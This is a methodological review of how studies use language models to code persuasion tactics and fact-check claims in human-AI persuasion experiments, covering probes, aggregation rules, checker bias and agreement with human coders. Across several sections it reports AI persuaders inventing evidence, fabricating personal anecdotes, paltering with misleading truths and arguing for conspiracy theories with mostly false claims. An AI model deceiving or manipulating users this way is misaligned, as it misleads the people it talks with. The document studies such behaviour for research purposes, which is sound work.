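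This bias is a particular problem for researchers testing whether a tactic works. If the coder is more likely to detect guilt appeals when people give in, guilt appeals will seem effective even if they do nothing.

The obvious remedy is to cut off the transcript at the message being labeled. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), which collects students' conversations with ChatGPT, gave the model coder each conversation only up to the student message it had to label. Petrova and colleagues also supplied only earlier turns as context, but at most five, so the coder would not have seen a worry mentioned ten turns earlier.

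Cutting off the transcript can lead to coding errors, because later messages sometimes clarify earlier ones. A persuader might claim that a vote is on Friday and admit two messages later that no date has been set. For codes such as false urgency, it makes sense to run a second pass over the full transcript and keep the two sets of labels separate.

A coder that labels whole conversations sees how they end. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the coder rated both how manipulative the persuader was and how well the simulated user resisted. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. Stronger manipulation may have worn the users down, but the same model made both ratings from the same transcripts, so it could also have inferred manipulation from a user's failure to resist. The coder also saw the persuader's private reasoning, which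 the user did not. This reasoning is useful evidence of intent, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with those of a coder that reads only the messages.

### Linear probes

Later text can indeed confuse a model, as Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, found when they tried to detect whether a conversation had ended in persuasion. They used linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran existing conversations through Llama-3.2-3b, a small open model, and took the activations from one of its later layers. For a list of activations *h*, the probe calculates:

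probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. *Wh* + *b* gives one score for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers trained one probe to tell successful persuasion from unsuccessful, and another to distinguish logical appeals, emotional appeals and appeals to credibility. They trained each on about 100 conversations per category, all written by GPT-4o. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation once the activations are available, so the researchers could apply it after every turn. Llama only processed the text of these conversations, so the probe is another kind of coder and its output doesn't show what the persuader intended.

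In the PersuasionForGood donation chats, which average 20 turns, the outcome probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. Both the probe and an ordinary prompt to Llama were less accurate when later turns were included. In one failed attempt, the predicted chance of success fell sharply when the person refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" GPT-4.1 had written some of the failed chats to balance the number of failures and successes, so both methods may partly have been distinguishing human writing from machine writing. That wouldn't obviously explain why later turns made them less accurate.

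The strategy probe is harder to judge. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on strategies with a kappa of only 0.33, so Jaipersaud and colleagues used the labels of another model, GPT-4.1-nano, as the standard. At most turns, the probe's average mix of strategies was closer to this standard than the mix Llama gave when prompted. But GPT-4.1-nano apparently labelled greetings as emotional appeals, so a coder could match its labels more closely by making the same mistake. The probe also has no category for "none of these", so it has to divide even a "hello" between logic, emotion and credibility.

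The researchers also tested probes on DailyPersuasion, a collection of conversations generated by GPT-4. The probes had to detect whether the other person had been persuaded, both in a single reply and in the same conversation as a whole.

| Probe | Single replies classified correctly | Whole conversations classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on conversations | 91% | 95% |
| Trained on single turns | 68% | 97% |

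The probe trained on single turns scores slightly better on whole conversations but much worse on individual replies. It found 97% of the replies in which someone was persuaded, but was right about only 60% of the replies it marked. Most of the conversations ended in successful persuasion, so a probe that predicts persuasion too readily will still be right about nearly all of them. The same could happen with tactics: if most conversations contain some flattery, a coder can score well on whole conversations while often marking the wrong messages. Researchers would notice only by checking each message's label.

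### Recording beliefs during the conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used their platform, PersuasionTrace, to have GPT-5 argue against each participant's initial view, usually over four turns. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every persuader message, and at the end. GPT-5.1 then scored the persuader's messages for logos (reasoning), pathos (emotion) and ethos (authority), with 0 for absent, 1 for somewhat present and 2 for dominant.

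The analyses cover 255 conversations. Among the participants whose ratings the researchers tracked over time, 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the persuader's side on average. Another 40 moved about 44 points, shifting most in the early turns and then moving partway back. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown this early swing.

The analysis of rhetoric makes less use of the turn-by-turn data, because the researchers averaged the scores over each conversation and compared them with the total change in belief. In 32 conversations on standard topics, people changed their beliefs less when the persuader relied more on ethos (p = 0.048), and the association was also negative in 750 debates from an earlier study. Logos and pathos had no clear association with the change in either dataset. These averages can't show whether people pulled back right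 after an appeal to authority or at some other point. Moore and colleagues call the finding exploratory and acknowledge that repeated questions may themselves encourage people to keep their answers stable.

The team also built a simulated participant that splits every persuader message into "atoms", roughly one argument each, and scores the rhetoric of each atom. A message that cites a study and then describes a bullied child would get two sets of scores, one for each argument. This is similar to claim-level coding, but it also covers emotional arguments that nobody could fact-check.

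### From message labels to conversation rates

Researchers who label messages often want a figure for each conversation. The simplest rule counts a conversation as positive if at least one of its messages is positive. *Efficient Intent-Based Filtering for Multi-Party Conversations Using Knowledge Distillation from LLMs* (2025) uses this rule to label what speakers in group conversations are trying to do. The rule suits tactics that matter even when used once, such as threats. Researchers can instead report the number or share of messages that use the tactic, either of which distinguishes a passing remark from repeated use.

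Akbulut and colleagues used two of these rules on the same labels. Their headline rates are shares of messages, but when they looked for links with belief change, they recorded whether each cue occurred anywhere in the conversation. Readers can't convert one figure into the other. Suppose every conversation had five persuader messages and 8.8% of all messages contained a cue. The share of conversations with a cue could be anywhere from 8.8%, if every message in those conversations had one, to 44%, if no conversation had more than one such message.

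Shares also depend on how researchers combine conversations of different lengths. Suppose one conversation has two persuader messages, both containing guilt appeals, and another has 18, none of which contain any. Pooling the messages, as Akbulut and colleagues did, gives 2 out of 20, or 10%. Calculating a share for each conversation, as Salvi and colleagues did, and then averaging gives 50%. The pooled figure describes the persuader's typical message, while the average describes what a typical participant experienced.

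### How false labels accumulate

The at-least-one rule is fragile because a single mistake is enough to change the result. Suppose a coder has a false-positive rate of *f*. It labels a clean message correctly with probability 1 − *f*. If its mistakes are independent of each other, it labels *n* clean messages correctly with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false label is:

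1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a false-positive rate of 2%, this is about 10% after five messages and 33% after 20. The other two rules behave differently:

| Clean conversation, *f* = 2% | Chance of at least one false label | Average share of messages falsely marked | Average number falsely marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 messages | 10% | 2% | 0.1 |
| 20 messages | 33% | 2% | 0.4 |

Under the at-least-one rule, a persuader who sends many messages will therefore look more manipulative than one who sends few, even if neither is manipulative. The share of messages flagged as manipulative doesn't have this problem, but it still needs correcting for the coder's errors.

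The formula applies to tactics as well as messages. A coder that checks one message for eight tactics, with a false-positive rate of 1% for each, has about an 8% chance of falsely marking at least one. Over 20 messages it makes 160 judgements, and the chance rises to 80%. A study could easily report that most conversations contained "some form of manipulation" when the persuader had used none.

The best argument for the at-least-one rule is that it compensates for missed tactics. If a coder catches only 60% of guilt appeals, it will still catch at least one in 94% of conversations that contain three (1 − 0.4³), again assuming independence. Requiring two marked messages instead of one would reduce the false alarm rate for clean 20-message conversations from 33% to 6%, but researchers would then miss the conversation about the father, where only the last message should be marked.

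Another option is to make each judgement stricter, as Salvi and colleagues did by counting a code only when three models agreed. If each model falsely marked 2% of descriptions and their errors were independent, all three would falsely mark the same description in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. Models tend to misread the same passages, so the real rate is surely higher.

Mistakes within a conversation are probably related too. If a persuader ends every message with the same harmless phrase and the coder mistakes it for pressure, the coder will tend to mislabel all of those messages. The average number of false labels stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer conversations. The chance that a clean 20-message conversation gets at least one would then be between 2% and 33%.

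Dependence between messages also makes results look more certain than they are. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested how 66 measures of the text related to labels of manipulation in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. When he treated all 11,639 exchanges as independent, he found 81 significant associations. Only 47 survived when he allowed for the similarity of exchanges within a conversation. One of his corrections estimates how many independent observations the data are really worth:

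effective number = *n* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between neighbouring exchanges. If it is 0.8, 200 exchanges provide only about as much information as 22 independent ones. Schessl's data came from five users, and his measures were mostly numerical properties of the text, so the proportion of false findings could be quite different for tactic labels. The problem still applies to persuasion experiments, where researchers assign people to conditions and each person contributes several messages. Researchers can avoid most of it by calculating one figure per conversation before running any tests, or by resampling whole conversations.

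## Studies that fact-check persuaders' claims automatically

Whether a claim is true comes closer to having a right answer than any other label a coder can give a persuasion transcript. The claim that a hospital admitted 212 children with asthma, for example, is either true or false, so automated fact-checking should be one of the easier kinds of model coding to test against human coders.

The main example is the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which later appeared in *Science*. GPT-4o extracted checkable claims from individual messages, and a version of it with web search scored them from 0 to 100. GPT-4o found about seven claims for every ten messages, so at least three messages in ten contained nothing to check.

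The checker scores only the claims that the extractor passes on. Suppose the persuader in Marlow Bay writes, "Since the next town brought in its charge, 40 new shops have opened there." The extractor might list the 40 new shops as a claim, and the checker might confirm it. But the persuader wants the participant to believe that the charge brought the shops, and the extractor could easily miss that claim because the sentence only implies it. An extractor that reads single messages can also miss what a claim refers to, as in "the figure has doubled since then".

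### Accuracy by persuader and prompt

The claims scored 77 on average, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' cut-off for calling a claim accurate. Accuracy varied widely between conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information prompt, which told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other prompts.

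With the information prompt, this persuader also made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Multiplying these counts by the accuracy rates gives about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the information prompt, and at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones without it. These estimates are rough because the researchers averaged accuracy over conversations. The information prompt probably gave participants about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. The accuracy percentages alone don't show the increase in true claims.

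GPT-4.5's accuracy showed a similar drop in two experiments, from 70% to 56% in one and from 82% to 72% in the other. The drops were fairly close in size, but accuracy with the same kind of prompt differed by 12 to 16 percentage points between the experiments. Random assignment makes the comparison between prompts fair within each experiment, but the overall level can still change from one experiment to another, whether because the company updated the model or for some other reason. The finding that the information prompt lowers GPT-4.5's accuracy is therefore better supported than any single figure for how accurate GPT-4.5 is.

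Accuracy also depended on training. The share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. In the average conversation, persuaders made 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, they averaged 22.5 claims, and 30% were inaccurate. How common false claims are doesn't show whether they help to change minds. The information prompt doesn't help every persuader. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that it made GPT models less persuasive.

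### What the two fact-checkers tested

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to rate a validation sample of 198 messages. For each message, the fact-checkers counted the checkable claims, scored every claim and gave the message an overall score. The researchers averaged the two fact-checkers' answers and compared them with the models'. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

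This is good evidence that the checker can distinguish mostly true messages from mostly false ones. It is weaker evidence for the comparisons between persuaders, because all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and none from the later version, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

That gap in the validation matters because more specific claims are harder to confirm. A checker can easily find a source for "traffic fell after the charge". If a persuader says that traffic fell by 11.3% on one road between March and June, the figure may be correct but missing from any search results. A checker that gives low scores to claims it can't confirm would penalise a persuader for being precise. The information prompt calls for this sort of detail, so part of the 16-point drop could come from claims that were hard to confirm. Invented statistics would produce the same drop, and a validation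 on 198 messages from a different version of the model can't show which explanation is right.

The choice of messages also raised the correlation. Their accuracy scores covered the range from 0 to 100 evenly, and correlations are higher when scores vary more. Suppose the fact-checkers' score for a message is the model's score plus some random disagreement. Then:

correlation = *s* / √(*s*² + *d*²)

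Here *s* is the standard deviation of the model's scores, a measure of how spread out they are, and *d* is the standard deviation of the disagreement. Evenly spaced scores from 0 to 100 have an *s* of about 29, so a correlation of 0.84 implies a *d* of about 19 points. If the scores of ordinary messages had an *s* of 15 (an invented figure), the same disagreement would give a correlation of only 0.62. The checker would be as good as before, but the correlation would be lower because scores of 70 and 85 are harder to tell apart than scores of 10 and 90.

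The 0.84 correlation for accuracy compares average scores for whole messages, while the headline result counts individual claims. Errors on individual claims can cancel out within a message, so agreement about those claims may be lower than 0.84 suggests. For example, a checker that rates a message's one true claim as false and its one false claim as true will still give the message the right average.

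### A checker that is always 15 points too low

More basically, a correlation can't reveal a constant offset. Suppose professional fact-checkers have scored five claims. Checker A gives every claim 15 points less than they do. Checker B avoids low scores by giving each claim half the fact-checkers' score plus 45.

| | Fact-checkers | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 90 | 75 | 90 |
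| Claim 2 | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| Claim 3 | 64 | 49 | 77 |
| Claim 4 | 56 | 41 | 73 |
| Claim 5 | 20 | 5 | 55 |
| Average score | 62 | 47 | 76 |
| Share of claims above 50 | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Correlation with fact-checkers | – | 1 | 1 |

Both checkers correlate perfectly with the fact-checkers. A correlation uses only each score's distance from the average of its own column, relative to that column's spread. Subtracting 15 points from every score also lowers the average by 15, so the distances stay the same, while halving every score halves both the distances and the spread. But the share of accurate claims, the figure people quote, could be 40%, 80% or 100% depending on who scored them.

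The same goes for counting claims. If an extractor found exactly half the claims in every message, its counts would have a correlation of 1 with those of a person who found them all.

The correlation of 0.84 therefore gives no support to the figure of 81%, even though readers will naturally think it does. This doesn't show that the checker in the British study had an offset. But if it were 15 points too harsh, the right figure would be the share of claims it scored above 35, or above 65 if it were 15 points too lenient. How far either would be from 81% depends on how many claims have middling scores.

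The simplest remedy is to report the average difference between the checker's scores and the fact-checkers', along with a table of how often both put a claim on the same side of 50. The average size of the errors, in either direction, would also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported this average for a different measure in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Five language models rated how far participants' social media posts supported a conspiracy theory, and one author rated 150 of the posts by hand. The correlation was 0.77, and the ratings differed by an average of 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A constant offset of 15 points would have made that average at least 15, so the 11-point figure rules out such an offset.

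A constant offset matters less for comparisons between conditions. If the checker scores every claim 15 points too low, the difference between two average scores stays the same, but the difference between two shares of accurate claims can change. Suppose one persuader's claims all deserve a 90 and another's all deserve a 60. With the cut-off at 50, the fact-checkers would call every claim accurate, but the checker would call all of the first persuader's claims accurate and none of the second's. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with average scores and got essentially the same results, so their comparisons don't depend on the cut-off.

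An offset that differs between conditions is more serious because it changes the averages too. This could happen if the checker is harsher on precise statistics and one prompt produces more of them, or if the persuaders write very differently. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-step pipeline on messages from AI and human persuaders, including champion debaters. The debaters typed live and averaged 54 words per message, while the AI averaged 294. A short, hurried message probably leaves more unsaid, and an extractor might miss implied claims that a person would notice.

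The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five after it. That difference is too large for any plausible extraction error to account for. The accuracy comparison is less clear-cut, because some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. To rank people and models on accuracy, researchers would need to know that the checker treats human and AI text alike.

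### Claims about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where a biased checker would be especially harmful. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A search-connected model from Perplexity scored the accuracy of the persuaders' claims.

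The persuaders that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the United States, the model arguing for Donald Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describes "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

The persuader may have learned worse material about one candidate, or the strongest arguments for that candidate may rest on weaker facts. The same gap would appear if the checker judged one side's claims more strictly, for example because its search engine favours news outlets that lean the other way.

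In response, Lin and colleagues compared the checker with professional fact-checkers and found high agreement, according to Costello and colleagues. They also tested whether the gap between pro-Harris and pro-Trump claims held across AI models, and compared the accuracy of different models in Canada and Poland. Repeating the result with other persuader models makes it less likely that one model's quirks caused it, but doesn't test the checker if the same checker scores them all.

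Agreement with professionals is more relevant, but a model can agree closely with them overall and still favor one side. Suppose each candidate's persuader makes four claims, and fact-checkers score both sets 60, 70, 80 and 90. The model gives the left-wing candidate's claims the same scores but scores each of the right-wing candidate's claims 10 points lower. Across all eight claims, its scores correlate with the fact-checkers' at 0.91, higher than in the British validation, even though the 10-point gap between the candidates comes entirely from the model's bias.

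A better test would calculate the average difference between the checker's scores and the professionals' scores separately for each candidate. If it is about zero for both, the checker isn't creating the gap. Some people will still suspect that professional fact-checkers themselves lean left. They would probably be more persuaded by scores from a politically mixed group who don't know which candidate each claim was meant to help.

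### Claims about conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues also used a Perplexity model to fact-check conversations in which a persuader argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Each of their 3,996 American participants chose a theory they were unsure about. In the experiments with GPT-4o, most persuaders were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, while one group was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

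Their pipeline sorts claims more carefully before using the scores. A small version of GPT-5 splits the persuader's messages into claims, sorts them into six categories and keeps only the specific, verifiable ones, excluding vague generalities, truisms and political value judgements. The model also records whether each claim supports the persuader's side, and the researchers calculate accuracy only from the claims that do. Otherwise a persuader could look more accurate by padding its messages with true background information or conceding points to the other side. In the first three experiments, the persuaders made about 35 claims per conversation, of which 12 or 13 were specific, checkable and relevant to the theory.

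In the results for GPT-4o, the checker's scores varied strongly with the persuader's instructions. The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40.

| Persuader | For the theory: average score | For the theory: false claims | Against the theory: average score | Against the theory: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 65.0 | 26.5% | 77.2 | 11.8% |
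| Standard model, may invent evidence | 67.5 | 22.8% | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard model, must be truthful | 85.6 | 5.9% | 89.9 | 4.0% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those from the British study. A claim that scores 45 counts as inaccurate there, but it isn't false here.

With conspiracy theories, the worry about bias is that a search-based checker will mostly find mainstream sources, and so might mark down anything said in favour of a theory, including the parts that are true. The last row of the table is some evidence against a large bias of this kind. When both persuaders had to be truthful, their average scores were only 4.3 points apart. If their claims were about equally accurate, a fixed penalty for supporting a theory could be no more than about 4 points, far too small to explain the 19.5-point gap in the row above. This makes a fixed penalty an unlikely explanation for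 the gap, but the penalty might be larger for bolder claims.

Costello and colleagues rely on tests by Lin and colleagues to show how well the checker agrees with people. Those tests concerned elections, which journalists cover intensively. Some conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landing and 9/11, have had as much attention. But about 47% of participants' descriptions didn't fit any of the 18 topics the researchers identified, and a search engine may find much less about an unusual theory. A checker that works well on claims about a presidential candidate could do noticeably worse on such theories.

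In a fourth experiment, newer models were asked to argue for the theories and were allowed to invent evidence. The share of claims that were false was 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was 3.6% for GPT-5.2, but that model tried to argue for the theory in only 21% of its conversations and usually argued against it.

Differences this large are unlikely to come from the checker alone. The false-claim rates themselves are harder to interpret, because a claim counts as supporting the persuader's side even if it only asserts the theory. When the researchers had the checker score the theories, it rated 91% of them false. A persuader that keeps repeating that the moon landing was staged would therefore raise its count of false claims without inventing any evidence. The pipeline already records whether a claim asserts the theory or offers evidence for it, so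 a separate false-claim rate for the evidence would show how much each model made up.

### What a truth score leaves out

A search cannot settle whether some of the claims persuaders make are true. In the peer reviews published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee asked whether the claim that Trump managed the COVID response effectively as president is a fact to check or an opinion. A pipeline can exclude such claims, as Costello and colleagues do with value judgements, but then the accuracy score covers less of what the persuader said. If the pipeline includes them, the score will depend heavily on the checker's own standards of effectiveness, and these are the claims where political bias could affect it most.

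Anecdotes are a clearer case. One prompt in the British study told persuaders to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives. A language model has no personal experiences, so "I sold my car last year and never missed it" is untrue when a chatbot writes it. But no web search will find a source that contradicts it, and an extractor may not list it as a checkable claim. A persuader could fill a conversation with invented stories and still get an excellent accuracy score if the only claims checked were two accurate statistics.

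A scale from completely inaccurate to completely accurate also has no clear score for a claim that the checker couldn't verify. Under the British study's rule, a score of 50 would count the claim as inaccurate, while a 55 would count it as accurate. Studies would do better to label unverifiable claims separately and report how many there are. Readers could then see whether a persuader scored badly because its claims were false or because the checker couldn't verify them.

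A checker can misjudge a true claim when its evidence is newer or older than the claim. The conversations in the British study took place between December 2024 and May 2025, but the checking didn't begin until April. A persuader that correctly gave the latest unemployment figure in December could lose points if the checker compared it with the April figure. If a persuader mentions something that happened the same day, a checker may find nothing about it or find only older reports that contradict it. Storing the date of each message and having the checker judge whether the claim was true on that date would prevent some of these errors. It can't help where the evidence is disputed, as with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, one of the topics participants chose.

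A low accuracy score doesn't show whether the persuader meant to deceive. In one condition of the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, which told it to provide plenty of facts. The model may have largely failed to follow the instruction to fabricate, or it may already have been making up a good deal without being asked.

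Researchers can't rely on participants' impressions either. In the 2026 study of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that the checker had rated inaccurate. If the checker is roughly right, people in these conversations can't tell when a persuader is making false claims. A badly wrong checker would also produce a correlation this low, but the checker's agreement with professionals elsewhere makes that explanation less likely.

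True statements that mislead are the hardest omission to repair. For example, a persuader might point out that the American flag moves in footage of the moon landing but leave out that the astronauts were handling the pole. A checker should give the claim a high score because the flag does move. Costello and colleagues call this tactic paltering, and they suspect that their truthful persuader used it a lot. Only 5.9% of that persuader's claims were false, but it raised participants' belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average. A checker that scores claims one at a time would miss paltering. A coder would have to read the whole argument and ask what a reasonable person would wrongly conclude from it, which is a judgement about tactics rather than a fact-check.

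## Comparisons between model coders and human coders

Researchers can't look up whether a message appeals to guilt, so they have to test a model's labels for tactics like this against people's labels for the same messages. How closely the labels match depends heavily on which messages the researchers choose and which people label them.

It also matters whether the human coders see the model's labels first. In Petrova and colleagues' study of donation chats, an expert reviewed 100 of the model's labels and confirmed 84. The team also compared the model's labels for 3,047 turns with those that Wang's research assistants had assigned years earlier, without seeing a model's labels. The two lists of strategies differed so much that the team had to merge both into three broad categories: appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. Even then, kappa was only 0.507. The mismatch between the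 lists explains some of the low agreement, and the 84% isn't corrected for chance, but someone who saw only the 84% would probably trust the labels too much.

Researchers should test the model on transcripts that they didn't use to write its instructions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism between GPT-4o and 452 people. They coded 57 transcripts by hand, used 38 to refine the coding prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept 19 for the test. On those 19, Gemini's labels matched the first coder's 92.1% of the time and a second, independent coder's 90.1% of the time. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement. One of the codes, for avoiding any real challenge to the user's view, applied to nearly every conversation, so a coder could do well on it by always marking it. And with only 19 transcripts, each disagreement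 about a code lowers the agreement on that code by about 5 percentage points.

### Clear examples and borderline ones

Akbulut and colleagues tested the model coder that produced DeepMind's figures on two samples for each of the eight tactics. One contained clear examples of messages with and without the tactic. The other, which they called a challenge set, contained up to 100 messages that an earlier version of the coder had marked as using the tactic.

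| | Clear examples | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the reference labels | Two to five professors who study manipulation or related subjects | Two people using written definitions and examples |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 57.3% |
| Precision | 92.8% | 69.9% |
| Recall | 93.8% | Not reported |

The clear examples show that the coder can apply the definitions when the answer is obvious. They are a poor guide to its performance on ordinary transcripts because they leave out messages that are hard to judge. The tactics were also much more common in this sample. If the three percentages are pooled over all eight tactics, they imply that about 39% of the examples contained the tactic in question. In the experiment, the coder found at least one of the eight tactics in only 8.8% of messages when the persuader had no instruction to manipulate. Precision would probably also be lower when the tactics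 are that rare.

The challenge set has the opposite problem. It contains many borderline messages and no obvious negatives, so a coder should do worse on it than on ordinary transcripts. But 57.3% is low even for a hard sample. Accuracy and precision together determine how the coder's marks relate to the people's:

share the people marked = (1 − accuracy) + (2 × precision − 1) × share the coder marked

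If DeepMind's updated coder marked 40% of the messages, the human coders must have marked about 59%, again assuming pooled figures. Marking every message would then have been right about 59% of the time, slightly more often than DeepMind's coder was. DeepMind's coder would have found only about 48% of the messages that the human coders marked. Whatever share it marked, its recall on this set can't have been higher than 76%.

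Even this is weak evidence of how many tactics the coder misses in general, because the set contains only messages that the earlier version had marked. A guilt appeal that version missed could not be included. To find missed tactics, people would have to read a sample of the messages that the coder left unmarked.

Akbulut and colleagues then asked experts to label a small number of messages from the challenge set. The experts agreed with the model at an alpha of 0.15 and with laypeople at an alpha of −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues therefore suggest that the model has learned "a more stable, albeit conservative, representation of manipulative cues" than laypeople have.

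That seems too generous to the model, because both values are close to chance. If each party had marked half of the messages, they would agree on about 50 in 100 by chance. An alpha of 0.15 would mean that the experts and the model agreed on about 57, and −0.046 would mean that the experts and the laypeople agreed on about 48. With a sample of 50 messages, for example, an alpha near zero could easily be off by 0.28 in either direction, so the difference between the two values may be noise. To establish that the model's labels are more stable, the team would need to show that it gives the same labels on a second run, or that the experts agree with one another. The validation appendix reports neither for the challenge set.

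The experts' labels also make the 57.3% accuracy harder to interpret. The laypeople the experts didn't agree with apparently set the reference labels for the challenge set. If the two groups' labels are unrelated, a coder that matched the experts perfectly could still score around 50% against the laypeople's labels. The low accuracy may therefore come from a poor coder, poor reference labels or definitions that nobody can apply to borderline messages.

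### Seventy-five book descriptions

Salvi and colleagues got much better results with their codes for how chatbots describe books. Two researchers independently labelled 75 descriptions, with an average kappa of 0.87. The reference labels counted a code as present only if both had marked it. The combined label of three models, which also required all of them to agree, matched the reference with an average kappa of 0.88. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90:

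F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a coder can't get a good score by marking everything or by marking only the most obvious cases.

The codes were probably easier to apply than DeepMind's. A coder can check the catalogue to see whether a chatbot has inflated a book's rating, and the models agreed perfectly with the human coders on claims that the catalogue contradicts. They also agreed perfectly on unfavourable comparisons with another recommended book, which don't require the catalogue but are easy to recognize because the description has to refer to the other book. The models did worst on understated descriptions, where the coder has to judge whether a description gives any reason for interest. Kappa was 0.71 for that code, and only 0.67 between the two researchers. Recognizing a guilt appeal that never mentions guilt seems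 closer to judging understatement than to checking a rating.

The comparison was also easier in other ways. Salvi and colleagues used a held-out sample of descriptions instead of collecting borderline cases. Researchers on the project set the reference labels, and they had presumably discussed many difficult examples while writing the codebook. The 0.88 is for the three models combined. The models agreed with each other less (an average kappa of 0.71) than the two researchers did, so a single model might have scored lower.

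With only 75 descriptions, several of the results are based on a handful of cases. For example, the published figures for social proof are possible only if the two researchers jointly marked it in three descriptions, so the models' recall of 100% means they found three out of three. A coder that misses 40% of cases would still find all three about 22% of the time. For unverifiable claims that a book was badly received, recall was 67%, or two out of three. The averages give each of these codes as much weight as understated description, which the researchers jointly marked in 23 descriptions.

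The 75 descriptions are good evidence that the models can apply the common codes in this codebook. To test the models on rare codes, the researchers would have needed to search for more examples and report those results separately to avoid distorting the overall figures.

### Agreement between people as a yardstick

Many researchers test whether a model agrees with human coders about as well as human coders agree with each other. Perfect agreement would be an unreasonable standard, because human coders also disagree among themselves.

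In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two members of the research team labelled persuasion strategies in 100 randomly chosen items. The kappa between them was 0.660. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.570 with one and 0.735 with the other, which the researchers describe as within the range of human variation. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules, with each pair labelling the same 30 responses. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the model.

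These results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to show that the model codes as well as a person. With 90 responses, a kappa of 0.76 could easily be off by about 0.14 in either direction. The true gap between the model and the human coders could be much larger than 0.05, or the model could be slightly better.

A model coder can also agree with human coders about as well as they agree with each other, while making different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) studied what 14 chatbots do when a user disputes their answer. One of its codes records whether the chatbot maintains its claim, softens it, drops it or replaces it. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. On this code, kappa was 0.52 between the model coder and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts.

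On the 100 responses that both experts labelled, the model agreed with the first expert less often than the second expert did. The experts gave the same label to 69 responses, and the model matched 31 of those (44.9%). Even if it had sided with the first expert on every response where the two disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100. The kappas make the model look almost as good as a second expert because the model's covers all 320 responses, while the experts' covers only these 100.

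Alnasser and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of judging how far a chatbot has revised its claim. When they merged the four labels into two, for keeping the claim or dropping it, the model matched 85.2% of the cases on which both experts agreed, which is within the range for the other codes (84% to 96%). So the model can usually tell whether a chatbot has given up its claim, but it seems to draw the line between maintaining and softening in a different place from the experts. Ambiguity in the responses doesn't explain this well, because the experts agreed on these cases. With the four-way code, the model's errors will probably include many cases that people find clear.

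Baranski and colleagues ran a similar check on their chats from economics experiments. When all three human assistants agreed on a label, the majority label of the three models differed from theirs in 4.3% of cases. When the assistants were divided, it differed in about 34%. Baranski and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between models and people come from ambiguous messages.

The reported counts support a weaker conclusion. The assistants agreed unanimously on most labels, so these labels still account for about 340 of the 730 disagreements, or nearly half. In about 190 of the 340, the models were divided among themselves, which Baranski and colleagues also count as ambiguity. But if three people read a message the same way and only the models disagree with each other about it, the problem may well be the models.

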